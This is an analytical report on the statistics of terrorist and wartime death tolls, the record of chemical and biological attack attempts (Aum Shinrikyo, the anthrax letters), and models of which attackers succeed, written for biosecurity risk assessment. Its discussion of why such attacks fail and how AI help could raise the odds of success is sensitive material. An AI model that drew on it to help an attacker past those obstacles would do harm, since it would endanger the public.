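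*Are U.S.A. School Shootings Black Swans?* (Lewis, 2023) fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the death tolls and their exceedance frequencies for 724 school shootings. The largest toll was 33 at Virginia Tech, including the gunman. The slope was 1.58, which corresponds to an exponent of 2.58. A slope above 1 implies a finite mean, although Lewis concludes that this distribution has none. Least-squares lines also estimate exponents less reliably than the maximum-likelihood method used for the terrorism fits.

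### Events within armed conflicts

Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel's 2018 study gives the broadest evidence on single events, such as a battle or a suicide bombing. It covers 105,685 events in 273 conflicts, each with at least 30 events. The researchers removed entries that combined several events into one toll, because such an entry could look like a single very deadly attack. They then fitted a power law to each conflict. The mean and median exponents were both 2.5, but the middle 95% of exponents ranged from 1.6 to 4.0. The power law failed the goodness-of-fit test for some conflicts.

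Spagat and colleagues tested whether the pattern could make predictions. They used the range of exponents from a random third of the conflicts to predict the mix of event sizes in the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median success rate was over 80% for predicting the ratio of events that killed at least 10 people to those that killed at least 20, but it was lower for very large events, where data are sparse.

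The predicted ranges were wide. Across all the conflicts, events with at least a given toll should be 1.5 to 8 times as common as events with at least twice that toll. Power laws gave narrower ranges than log-normals with little or no loss of accuracy. However, that comparison used events with at least 10 and at least 15 deaths, so it is weak evidence about which curve is better for tolls in the thousands.

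In 50 of the conflicts, no event killed more than 20 people. The researchers argue that these conflicts could still produce much larger events. That is plausible where fighters have access to deadlier weapons, but the researchers assume that the curve also holds for events larger than any in the data.

### Whole wars

Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in 1948 that the death tolls of whole wars follow a power law. In 2018 Clauset tested the idea on 95 wars between states and estimated an exponent of 1.53. A war's death toll is the sum of deaths in many separate events, so the exponent for wars need not match the one for battles. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) argues that a simple relationship connects the two exponents.

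*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) found power-law tails with similar exponents for deaths in conflicts and in natural disasters. Heavy tails are therefore not specific to violence, and a power law alone is weak evidence for any particular theory of how people fight.

Cirillo and Taleb's 2015 study goes back much further, covering 565 wars and mass killings since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to the 331 that killed more than 25,000. The fit corresponds to an exponent of about 1.67, which is low enough to imply an infinite mean.

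Ancient death tolls are uncertain, and historians sometimes combine many campaigns into one event, such as the Mongol invasions. Cirillo and Taleb tested the effect of these problems by resampling the wars 100,000 times. The fit implied a finite mean in fewer than 0.5% of the samples. Varying the Second World War's toll within the range of historians' estimates made almost no difference.

### Can war deaths have an infinite mean?

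The world population caps the death toll of any war, so the dispute is about what to do when the data suggest an infinite mean. The average of past wars is one answer, but a single new war could change it greatly. Cirillo and Taleb instead estimate what they call the shadow mean, in four steps:

1. They scale each past toll to a world population of 7.2 billion, so a war that killed 1% of humanity counts as 72 million deaths.
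2. They transform the tolls so that the upper limit moves to infinity. If L is the smallest toll included, H is the world population and Y is the scaled toll, the new value is L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L)).
3. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the transformed values.
4. They convert the fitted curve back to actual deaths and calculate its mean.

The transformation hardly changes the death tolls of most wars. The scaled toll of the Second World War rises from about 228 million to about 231 million. The toll of a war that killed half of humanity would rise from 3.6 billion to 5 billion.

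For wars with at least 145,000 scaled deaths, the shadow mean is 36.9 million, about twice the sample average of 17.7 million. The shadow mean rises to 40.4 million with a population limit of 9 billion.

The method solves the mathematical problem, but its estimate depends heavily on wars that have never happened. The deadliest conflict in the data relative to population, the Three Kingdoms wars in China, killed about 19% of humanity. Under the fitted parameters, more than half of the shadow mean comes from wars that would kill a larger share. The curve might keep its shape for such wars, but no observation can confirm it. The sample average has the opposite fault, because it gives them no weight.

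The same data are relevant to the "long peace", the idea, associated with Steven Pinker, that war has declined since 1945. Wars that killed at least 5 million people were 93 years apart on average, so Cirillo and Taleb argue that several decades without one are weak evidence of a decline. Clauset calculated that the post-1945 pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant trend. Neither result shows that the risk has stayed the same.

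### Lone attackers and organisations

Lone attackers committed 97.6% of the shootings in Fox's database, including those in Orlando and Las Vegas. Lone attackers elsewhere have killed more people than died in either of those shootings. Anders Breivik killed 77 in Norway in 2011 with a bomb and guns, and a man driving a truck killed 86 in Nice in 2016. Organisations carried out every terrorist attack known to have killed more than 500 people.

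That gap does not mean the average attack by an organisation is deadlier. Most attacks by organisations kill few people, while mass-shooting databases exclude attacks with fewer than four deaths, so the two averages are not comparable. Spagat and colleagues' fits for 60 terrorist organisations do not make the comparison possible either, because they include only organisations with at least 30 attacks.

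Experience does not seem to make a terrorist organisation's attacks deadlier. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2012) found roughly the same heavy-tailed distribution of death tolls for new and very experienced groups.

Violence can still build up before the worst attacks. *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* (Martens, Sainudiin and colleagues, 2014) examined attacks that killed at least 21 people, which accounted for 3.5% of terrorist attacks and half of all deaths. Groups tended to attack more often and kill more people per attack beforehand, but a lone attacker who strikes only once has no earlier attacks that could show this pattern.

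### Guns, bombs, vehicles and knives

Which weapon kills the most people per attack depends on where the attacks take place and how many fail. A study of 2,817 terrorist attacks in wealthy Western countries from 2002 to 2016 found that 49% used explosives, 36% arson, 9.2% firearms and 5.4% vehicles, according to Medical Xpress (2017). Firearms caused 55% of the deaths. Scientific American's *Gun Terrorism Is the Deadliest Kind* reports that guns were four times deadlier per attack than other methods, but the shares of attacks and deaths above imply about 12 times.

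Such averages include many bombings and arson attacks that killed nobody. Among the deadliest attacks on crowds, however, the death tolls from bombs and guns overlap. *Terrorist Attacks against Concerts and Festivals* covers 146 attacks from 1970 to 2019, with a median of 1 death and a mean of 5.6. The deadliest was a bombing in Iraq that killed 100 people, followed by the assault on the Bataclan in Paris, which killed 93. The Las Vegas shooting killed 60, and a bombing in Pakistan killed 52.

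Vehicle and knife attacks can also be deadly, but they usually kill few people. The *T2V Weapon Brief* from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, covers attacks by extremists in the United States. Those using weapons other than firearms killed 35 people, 30 of them with vehicles, knives or other sharp objects. Worldwide, most attacks with edged weapons kill or injure only one or two people, according to *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades*. Their victims are more likely to die than those of guns or bombs, with 2.45 people killed for each one wounded.

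### How a cap bends the tail

A severity cap has little effect on the distribution until death tolls come close to it. Suppose attacks follow a power law with an exponent of 2.4 above 10 deaths, but none can kill more than 1,000 people. If C is the cap, the survival formula becomes

P(X ≥ x) = [(x / x_min)^−(alpha − 1) − (C / x_min)^−(alpha − 1)] / [1 − (C / x_min)^−(alpha − 1)]

The share of attacks with at least 100 deaths falls only from 4.0% to 3.8%, but the share with at least 500 falls from 0.42% to 0.26%, and the share with at least 900 from 0.18% to 0.025%. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the power law's straight line bends down near the cap.

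The bend is hard to see in practice. A record of 1,000 such attacks would contain about four with at least 500 deaths if there were no cap and two or three if there were a cap, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Some limits are gradual, for example when each additional victim is harder to reach. A common model is the truncated power law, whose density is proportional to x^−alpha × e^(−lambda x), given in *Heavy-tailed distributions of confirmed COVID-19 cases and deaths in spatiotemporal space*. The exponential factor hardly matters for small x but dominates once x is well above 1/lambda.

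### How a mixture can look like a power law

The combined death tolls of several attack modes can resemble a power law even if no single mode follows one. Suppose there are three modes, each with exponentially distributed death tolls. Mode A has 1,000 attacks with an average of 10 deaths, mode B has 40 attacks with an average of 100, and mode C has an expected 1.6 attacks with an average of 1,000. Each mode has a practical cap, because only one attack in 22,000 kills more than ten times its mode's average.

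| Deaths, at least | Mode A | Mode B | Mode C | All three | Power law, alpha = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 368 | 36 | 1.6 | 406 | 406 |
| 20 | 135 | 33 | 1.6 | 170 | 154 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 15 | 1.4 | 16 | 16 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.03 |

The combined figures stay fairly close to the power law up to 2,000 deaths, because each mode accounts for attacks at death tolls the previous one rarely reaches. At 10,000 deaths, the power law overstates the number of attacks by a factor of about 350, because there is no fourth mode to account for attacks that large.

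The example works because each mode is ten times deadlier than the one before but 25 times rarer. Real modes might follow such a pattern if deadlier attacks are harder to carry out, but they need not. *Estimating the number of serial killers that were never caught* (2021), which found that the number of murders per killer follows a power law, uses a related idea. Its simplest model gives an exponential distribution, but an extension of it gives a power law.

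### Predicting attacks of a new kind

In the example, a record of mode A alone would suggest that attacks with 500 deaths are practically impossible. Adding mode B to the record would still not reveal mode C. Extending the combined power law happens to give the right answer at 2,000 deaths but a very wrong one at 10,000. An analyst cannot determine which of these situations applies from the fit to past attacks, because it contains no information about the frequency or cap of a mode that has never succeeded.

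*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* includes a calculation, which it labels "naive", of the chance that an attack with chemical or biological weapons kills more than 5 billion people. It assumes that the chance of an attack reaching a given size is inversely proportional to the square root of that size, which gives about 1 in 70,000. This assumption corresponds to a power-law exponent of 1.5, the same as in Clauset, Young and Gleditsch's fit to chemical and biological attacks. The largest event in that fit was the Tokyo subway attack, which used a poison that could not spread from person to person as a disease can.

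An estimate for such a mode of attack has to be based on other evidence: how many people have tried it, at which stage they failed, and what would limit the death toll if someone succeeded.

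## Chemical and biological attackers: how many tried and why most failed

The fullest public count of attempts to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons comes from START at the University of Maryland. Its database covers non-state groups and individuals and excludes most purely criminal cases. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, lists 593 events from 1990 to 2024, ranging from early plots to fatal attacks. The public search tool, the University of Maryland's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*, lists its last update as 31 December 2024.

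| Events, 1990–2024 | Number | Share of all events |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded events | 593 | 100% |
| Attacks and attempted attacks | 284 | 48% |
| Attacks that apparently injured someone | 159 | 27% |
| Attacks known to have killed someone | 65 | 11% |

The weapons killed at least 546 people over those 35 years, fewer than the 2017 truck bombing in Mogadishu. About 84% of the attacks involved chemicals and 10% (28 attacks) involved a biological agent. Since 2011, all the biological attacks have involved toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, rather than living organisms.

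These weapons are rare in terrorism. *Breaking taboos*, a study of why insurgents use them, counts 433 cases among 181,691 terrorist incidents worldwide from 1970 to 2017, or 0.24%.

A few organisations account for much of the total. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo caused a surge in attacks in the early 1990s, as did al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during an insurgency. Individuals account for 14% of events, and small independent cells for another 8%. The number of events has mostly fallen since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. A model that assumes a steady attempt rate per million people fits organisations badly, because one group can change the worldwide figure for several years.

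### What "successful" means

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, uses an earlier version of the same database to estimate how often people who want such a weapon manage to get one.

| Who or what | Attempts | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| Individuals | 82 | 21 | 26% |
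| Biological agents | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Individuals seeking biological agents | 48 | 10 | 21% |

Righetti describes a success as obtaining a weapon, but the 263 "successes", 26 of them biological, are probably attacks and attempted attacks. Binder's slightly later version has similar totals for attacks and attempted attacks, with 284 overall and 28 biological.

The difference matters because START's researchers sort events by the furthest stage reached. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a plot is anything from a group discussion to a failed attempt to acquire an agent, possession means acquiring an agent but not using it, and an attack means using one. If Righetti's successes are attacks, people who obtained an agent but never used it count as failures, so the share who obtained one is higher than 45%.

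Binder's report also has a "success %" column, which is attacks divided by events. Anti-abortion extremists score 100% because all 22 of their recorded events were attacks, whether or not anyone was hurt. Right-wing extremists score 9%, with two attacks in 22 events.

Only 65 of the 284 attacks, or 23%, are known to have killed anyone. For another 28, public information does not establish how many people the weapon killed, and excluding them raises the share to 25%. Binder gives 31.3%, which matches neither calculation.

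### The twentieth-century record

In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (1998) examined every public allegation that terrorists, criminals or covert state agents had used, acquired, threatened to use or shown interest in biological agents during the twentieth century. The 2001 revision covers 269 cases. Terrorists were the alleged culprits in 54, and Carus could confirm 27 of those 54.

| Furthest stage reached | Confirmed terrorist cases |
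|---|---|
| Threat or hoax | 13 |
| Interest in an agent | 6 |
| Acquired an agent | 3 |
| Used an agent or tried to | 5 |

Only one of the five groups in the last row is known to have harmed anyone. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious movement with a commune in Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella to make local people too ill to vote in an election. About 751 people fell ill and 45 went to hospital, but nobody died.

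Righetti uses the same table to derive a 57% success rate (8 of 14 cases) at acquiring a biological agent. The 14 cases exclude threats and hoaxes, which is reasonable for people who never looked for an agent. However, the eight successes include Aum Shinrikyo, and Carus found no evidence that the cult ever produced a working pathogen or toxin. The rate falls to 1 in 14 if success means harming someone.

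Carus confirmed more criminal cases than terrorist ones. Criminals acquired an agent in 23 cases and used it in 16 of them, usually against particular people. Cases of all kinds became far more common in the 1990s, when 153 of the 180 confirmed cases outside state programmes occurred. Most of that increase came from threats and hoaxes, which make up 137 of the 180, so it is a poor measure of how many people were seriously trying.

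### Attempts missing from the record

Binder's team used only public sources and interviewed no investigators, so it missed plots that police stopped quietly and plots whose planners gave up without telling anyone. According to an FBI document that Righetti cites, local police in the United States do not have to report an ideologically motivated crime they handled themselves.

Public records may miss many would-be attackers. For ricin, a plant toxin, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over 30 times the rate of public incidents. The specialists may know of cases that police kept secret, but outsiders cannot check the claim, and "intend" may include people who did much less than those in the public cases.

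Coverage also depends on the country. The United States accounts for 21% of the events and 35% of the individuals in START's separate file on attackers. Binder thinks the openness of American courts explains most of this. Chinese authorities reported 22 events by a single group in 1998 and only two other events in the 35 years.

Failures are easier to miss than successes, so the recorded success rate is probably too high. Suppose all ten successes by individuals seeking biological agents became public, but only one in ten failures did. The 38 recorded failures would then represent 380 real ones, and the success rate would be 2.6% (10 in 390) instead of 21%.

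This error cancels out when a model takes both the number of attempts and the success rate from the same record, because 48 attempts at 21% and 390 attempts at 2.6% both produce ten attacks. But a modeller who adds unseen attempts and keeps the recorded success rate will overestimate the number of attacks, since 390 attempts at 21% would produce about 81.

The number of hidden failures also affects how much difference AI could make. If AI help turned one failure in 20 into a success, 38 failures would mean about two more successful attacks, while 380 would mean 19 more, almost tripling the total.

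Some successful attacks are probably missing from the record too. Carus notes that nearly all bioterrorists tried to keep their use of an agent secret, often because the plan relied on the outbreak looking natural. The first official account of the Rajneeshee attack appeared 13 years after it happened. An attack that killed hundreds of people would be much harder to overlook, so the record is most reliable for the deadliest attacks.

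### Estimates of intent

Righetti estimates how often lone attackers try to start an epidemic, counting only people who put in at least a month of serious effort. No terrorist is known to have started one, so Righetti uses reference classes, which are sets of comparable events with better data.

| Reference class | Data | Rate per million people a year |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals who sought biological agents other than toxins | about 6.5 science graduates in 30 years, out of 21 million | 0.01 |
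| Past attackers who might have chosen an epidemic | about 2.5 cases in 54 years, out of 21 million | 0.002 |
| Plots to kill a US president | 32 since the Second World War, out of 175 million adults | 0.1 in the main text, 0.0025 in the appendix |
| US mass shootings | 845 in 43 years, out of 250 million adults | 0.08 |
| Airline pilots who crashed on purpose | 6 in 54 years, out of 333,000 | 0.3 |
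| Americans with extreme beliefs | 0.1 expected attempts a year, out of 210 million adults | 0.0005 |

The calculation for biological agents starts with 13 individuals in START's data. At least half of those whose education is known had a degree, and applying that share to all 13 gives about 6.5 graduates. Righetti divides 6.5 by 30 years and by the 21 million science graduates worldwide who could afford to try.

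For the estimate from beliefs, Righetti uses surveys and the sizes of online communities to estimate that about 330,000 American adults hold views, such as hatred of humanity, that in their most extreme form could justify causing an epidemic. Righetti estimates that about 27,000 hold the extreme form, then applies the rate at which other extremists turn to violence and assumes that 10% to 50% of the resulting attempts would aim to cause an epidemic. The median result is one such attempt every ten years in the United States.

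The main text and the appendix give different rates for presidential plots because the main text uses the wrong number of person-years. It divides 32 plots by 400 million person-years, but 175 million adults over nearly 80 years make about 14 billion. The correct rate, given in the appendix, is roughly one plot per 430 million person-years, about 40 times lower than the main text's 0.1 per million.

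Righetti estimates 0.03 per million for science graduates, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. The estimate is 0.3 for people with doctorates in laboratory biology and 0.01 for everyone else. An appendix gets 0.001 by averaging the estimates from incidents and beliefs. The reference classes seem to support a figure below 0.03. For example, Righetti judges that epidemic terrorism is at least ten times rarer than mass shootings, which would make the figure at most 0.008.

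The best argument for a higher rate is that the record probably misses some attempts. At 0.03 per million, science graduates would make about 0.6 attempts a year, nearly three times the recorded number. If the specialists are right about ricin, that increase would be a small correction. On the other hand, most people in the record who sought a biological agent were not trying to start an epidemic.

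Righetti also drew on a survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions). Their answers imply about 10 attempts a year per million trained biologists and 0.1 per million other people. Righetti treats these as upper limits because some answers were implausible, including two that implied one person in every thousand would make an attempt.

Past forecasts are a reason to be careful with such surveys. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American figures predicted after the 1995 Tokyo subway attack that a mass-casualty attack with these weapons would occur within five or ten years. In a survey published in 2005, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%. Smaller chemical attacks did occur, but the 546 deaths recorded since 1990 are far fewer than the mass-casualty warnings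 suggested.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo ran the largest known non-state biological weapons programme. The cult believed that the world was about to end and eventually decided to hasten that end. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. It spent an estimated $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. The head of its biological work had studied for a doctorate in virology.

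*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) reconstructs the group's programme, partly from interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early part of that study, describes failures at every stage between 1990 and 1993.

| Stage | What happened |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | The cult probably never obtained a strain that could harm people |
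| Production | It made hundreds of tonnes of liquid, some of it contaminated, which had no effect on test animals |
| Delivery | It released the material anyway, with crude equipment, and apparently made nobody ill |
| Detection | Police took samples after neighbours complained about a smell, but nobody tested them until after the 1995 attack |

Any one of the first three failures would have prevented deaths on its own. Bleek argues that even with a dangerous strain, the cult would probably have struggled to grow it, and that if it had succeeded, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it. It is therefore hard to say how much any single improvement would have helped the cult.

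The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, instead concluded that American officials had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

Aum's chemical weapons did kill people, though far fewer than it wanted. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) describes three releases of the nerve agent sarin within about a year. The first, in March 1994, failed during delivery and contaminated the cult's own operators. The second killed seven people in Matsumoto that June, and the third killed 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

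The Tokyo attack injured more than 5,500 people, over 400 for every person it killed. Although its total casualties were enormous, its death toll only just passes the threshold of 10 for a severe attack.

### The anthrax letters

In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American media outlets and members of Congress. At least 22 people developed the disease and five died (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*). The FBI attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory. Ivins died in 2008, before any court had tested the evidence.

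If the FBI was right, one trained person succeeded at the acquisition and production stages where a rich organisation had failed. This suggests expertise matters more than money, although Ivins also had access to the organism, a working laboratory and a legitimate reason to be there, so we can't tell from this case how far expertise alone would have taken him. Sophisticated biological plots are extremely rare in Binder's data, and they too all involved criminals with inside access.

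The attacker was probably not trying to kill many people. Righetti mentions the suspicion that Ivins wanted political support for continued anthrax vaccine research, and Jefferson and colleagues say the letters were meant to cause panic and disruption. The five deaths are therefore a poor guide to how many people a similarly skilled attacker could kill.

The Ivins case also provides a rough check on the estimates of intent. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money to attempt an attack. One attacker among them in 30 years is a rate of 0.2 per million people a year, close to Righetti's 0.3. But with only one case, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.006 to 1.2, and Ivins was not trying to start an epidemic.

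### Skill and organisation

Many researchers blame the failures on a lack of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to put into words. Jefferson and colleagues distinguish three kinds: know-how that could be written down but hasn't been, physical skill that comes only with practice, and knowledge held by teams of specialists who are used to working together.

Some of the evidence comes from beginners doing harmless biology. In iGEM, an international competition for students who engineer living cells, teams usually get a lot of help from senior academics. Even so, one student who had hoped to learn laboratory work gave up after a few weeks because there was no time to master the basics. Amateurs in Manchester struggled even to measure small amounts of liquid, which experienced members said had taken them weeks to learn.

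Aum's record fits this explanation fairly well. The head of its biological work was trained in virology and had little practical experience with bacteria. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig as saying that growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel", whereas trained chemists can rely more on written instructions. That would help explain why the cult's chemical programme got further than its biological one.

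Poor management, as well as lack of skill, contributed to Aum's failures. The group released its liquid even though tests on mice had shown no effect. Its leader changed priorities on a whim, and members had short attention spans and neglected technical problems. Bleek thinks this bungling hindered Aum as much as the difficulty of the task did, and that a better-run group might do better.

Experts also disagree about how much skill is needed. Some whom Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to make a virus outside their own specialism, while others thought that most novices could manage. The studies of students and amateurs predate modern chatbots, which might pass on some unwritten know-how but are less likely to replace physical practice.

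Attackers can kill several people without advanced training. START's file on individual attackers includes 12 people who each killed at least five, and who killed 203 in total. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. A lack of skill therefore better explains why there have been no very large biological attacks than why most plots kill nobody.

### Easier weapons

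Some attackers give up on chemical or biological weapons because a bomb or a gun is simpler. Of 32 CBRN plots that attackers are known to have abandoned, at least 12 led to a conventional plot. The true share could be higher, because a successful bomber who had once considered a chemical attack may never have told anyone.

Attackers can also switch to chemical weapons when another method fails. In 2017 a cell in Sydney, directed by Islamic State, dropped a plan for a chemical attack and tried to put a bomb on an aircraft. When that failed, it returned to chemical weapons, and police then stopped it. Aum similarly moved to chemical weapons after its biological attacks failed.

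Attackers' preferences depend on how hard each weapon seems, so those preferences offer less protection if the harder weapons become easier to make. Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers who work on a biological weapon for a month would continue for three months. If AI helped attackers get results quickly, some of those who would otherwise quit could keep going, even if the final steps remained just as difficult.

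### Weak intent

Most terrorists may not want mass casualties. *Biological warfare and bioterrorism*, a course on non-proliferation, notes that few terrorists have considered biological agents and even fewer have seriously tried to develop them. It describes a crude, small attack as likely but a sophisticated, large one as unlikely.

Jefferson and colleagues go further and say that all three confirmed terrorist attempts to use biological agents against people were small and aimed more at panic and disruption than at many deaths. This is true of the Rajneeshees and probably of the anthrax letters, but not of Aum Shinrikyo. The cult released material in Tokyo hoping to start the apocalypse, and there were few victims because the material did not work.

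Carus describes R.I.S.E., a small American group with aims similar to Aum's, whose founders wanted to kill most of the human race and start again. Such groups are rare, but they matter more to the tail of the severity distribution than ordinary terrorists do, because they would use a more lethal weapon if they could get one.

Organisations with a wider following have a reason to avoid contagious diseases, which could kill their supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread between people, according to sources that Righetti cites. Lone attackers may be less restrained because they have fewer allies to protect. But they usually choose simpler plots, so any greater willingness to kill indiscriminately may not lead to more serious attempts.

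### Leaks and arrests

In START's data, 309 events ended before an attack. The attackers are known to have abandoned only 32 of these, and police appear to have stopped most of the rest. These figures exaggerate the importance of detection compared with loss of interest, because arrests lead to trials and news reports, whereas a person who gives up in private leaves no trace. Police also sometimes arrest people whose plans would never have worked.

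Many lone attackers give themselves away. Righetti collects three studies of how often they leak their plans:

- Schuurman and colleagues (2018) found that 26% revealed specific intentions.
- Ellis and colleagues (2016) found that 21% shared some details of the planned attack.
- Hamm and Spaaij (2015) found that 76% leaked something, under a broader definition.

Righetti treats leaking specific plans as a sign of failure, which means at most 74–80% of lone attackers would get past the practical obstacles. But a leak leads to an arrest only if someone hears it, takes it seriously and tells the police.

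Lone attackers may be able to avoid arrest for a long time. Smith and colleagues (2015) found that lone attackers in the United States were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, compared with 370 days for groups. The lone attackers may have done little during much of that time, so the figure does not show that someone could run a laboratory unnoticed for five years.

Comparisons with other crimes do not narrow the range much. Two of the 32 plots against American presidents injured the target (6%), while 18 of 23 sophisticated robberies succeeded (78%). Presidents are unusually well protected, and the robberies were probably chosen for study because they were impressive, so neither group is a close match for a biological plot.

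### Attacks that kill nobody

Conventional terrorists often fail to kill anyone too. Using the Global Terrorism Database, Righetti finds that only about 25% of terrorist attacks in Europe and 11% in the United States cause a death. Some of the attackers who killed no one wanted only to damage property, but many presumably meant to kill.

A similar share of chemical and biological attacks, about 23–25% in START's data, are known to have killed someone, although the mix of countries and motives is different. This suggests that attackers who manage to use such a weapon are no less likely to kill someone than other terrorists.

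The 65 fatal attacks killed an average of only about eight people each, and many of the attackers were organisations operating in war zones. For a lone attacker to kill thousands, AI would have to help them both reach the point of attack and overcome the obstacles that have kept almost all of these attacks small.

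## A model of few strong attackers and many weak ones

Potential biological attackers range from individuals with little money or training to governments with large laboratories. Weak attackers are far more numerous, but each is much less likely to succeed. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) used a simple model to estimate which kind is more likely to be behind an attack. They concluded that the attacker would probably be strong, but that weak attackers quickly become the more likely source if an attack takes fewer steps.

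The model makes three assumptions:

1. Attackers differ in power, a single number that stands for their resources and ability. Power follows a power law, so there are many weak attackers and a few very strong ones.
2. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. It is low for weak attackers, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near 100%.
3. An attack requires N steps, and an attacker's result at one step does not affect the next.

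### Multiplying the steps

An attacker who passes each of five steps 30% of the time has about a 0.24% chance (0.3^5) of completing all five. The table shows how different kinds of help change that chance.

| Change | Chance of success | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24% | – |
| Raise one step from 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.73% | 3 times |
| Remove one step | 0.81% | 3.3 times |
| Raise all five steps from 0.3 to 0.45 | 1.8% | 7.6 times |

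Strong attackers gain much less. Someone who passes each step 90% of the time already succeeds 59% of the time, and removing a step raises that only to 66%.

This difference explains why the number of steps affects who the culprit is likely to be. Suppose there are n_w weak attackers, who pass each step with chance w, and n_s strong ones, who pass with chance s. Then

weak successes / strong successes = (n_w / n_s) × (w / s)^N

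and weak attackers carry out more attacks whenever

N < ln(n_w / n_s) / ln(s / w)

If there are 1,000 weak attackers for each strong one, and their chances of completing each step are 0.3 and 0.9 respectively, the two groups have equal expected numbers of successes at 6.3 steps. A successful attack is therefore more likely to come from a weak attacker if it requires six steps or fewer, and from a strong one if it requires seven or more. Each step removed triples the number of weak successes relative to strong ones.

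### The full range of power

With a continuous range of power, the density of attackers at power x is proportional to x^−alpha. If s(x) is their chance of passing a step, the density of successful attackers is proportional to

x^−alpha × s(x)^N

A common choice of S-shaped curve is the logistic, which has its S shape when power is on a logarithmic scale:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + (d / x)^k)

Here d is the power at which an attacker passes half the time, and k sets how steeply the chance rises.

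To find the most likely culprit, compare attackers in bands of equal width on the logarithmic scale. A 1% increase in power makes attackers about (alpha − 1)% rarer. It also raises their chance at each step by k(1 − s)%, and their chance of completing the chain by N times as much. The number of successes peaks where these effects balance:

N × k × (1 − s) = alpha − 1, or s = 1 − (alpha − 1) / (N × k)

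As N grows, s approaches 1, so the most likely culprit is an attacker strong enough to pass almost every step. If N × k is less than alpha − 1, the effects never balance, and the weakest attackers are the most likely culprits.

The next table applies these formulas to an invented population with an alpha of 2. The curve has d = 10 and k = 0.95, so the odds of passing a step rise about ninefold with each tenfold increase in power. The last four columns give the expected number of successful attackers.

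| Power | Attackers | Chance per step | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 313 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 810 | 590 | 349 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 98.8% | 99 | 98 | 94 | 88 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.9% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Attackers with a power of at least 100 make up 1% of this population. They account for 98% of successes when an attack takes ten steps, 69% when it takes five and 21% when it takes two. The very strongest attackers never account for the most attacks because there are so few of them.

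Cutting the chain from five steps to two raises the number of successes from about 1,000 to 4,400. Attackers with a power of 1 or 10 account for 93% of the increase.

The model compares attackers with one another, so it does not predict how often attacks will happen. It treats power as one quantity, although Aum Shinrikyo's money did not make up for its lack of skill. The example also assumes that attackers at every level are equally willing to try. Nobody has measured how power is distributed among real attackers. Righetti's estimates for real populations group people by education instead of by power.

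### Why average success rates mislead

Multiplying the average success rates of the steps usually underestimates the chance of completing all of them, because people who pass one hard step are more likely to pass the next. Suppose 10% of attackers are skilled and pass each step 90% of the time, while the rest pass about 23% of the time. The average is 30%, as in the first example, but skilled attackers make up a growing share of those who remain after each step.

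| Step | Share of those attempting it who pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 5 | 87% |

The chance of completing all five steps is 6%, about 25 times the 0.24% calculated from the average rates. Skilled attackers account for 99% of the successes.

Sandberg and Nelson's model allows for this effect, because its steps are independent only among attackers of equal power. In the invented population above, the average attacker passes a step 14% of the time. Raising that rate to the fifth power, for five steps, gives a success rate of 0.006%, but the population's true success rate is 0.9%.

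A modeller can avoid the error by estimating each step's success rate among people who have completed all the earlier steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* defines its rates for cyberattacks this way, so multiplying them is correct. However, it uses the same rates for attackers of different ability and acknowledges that it neglects correlation between stages. Experiments that test each step on a new group of volunteers have a similar problem, because they do not measure how often people who pass one step would pass the next.

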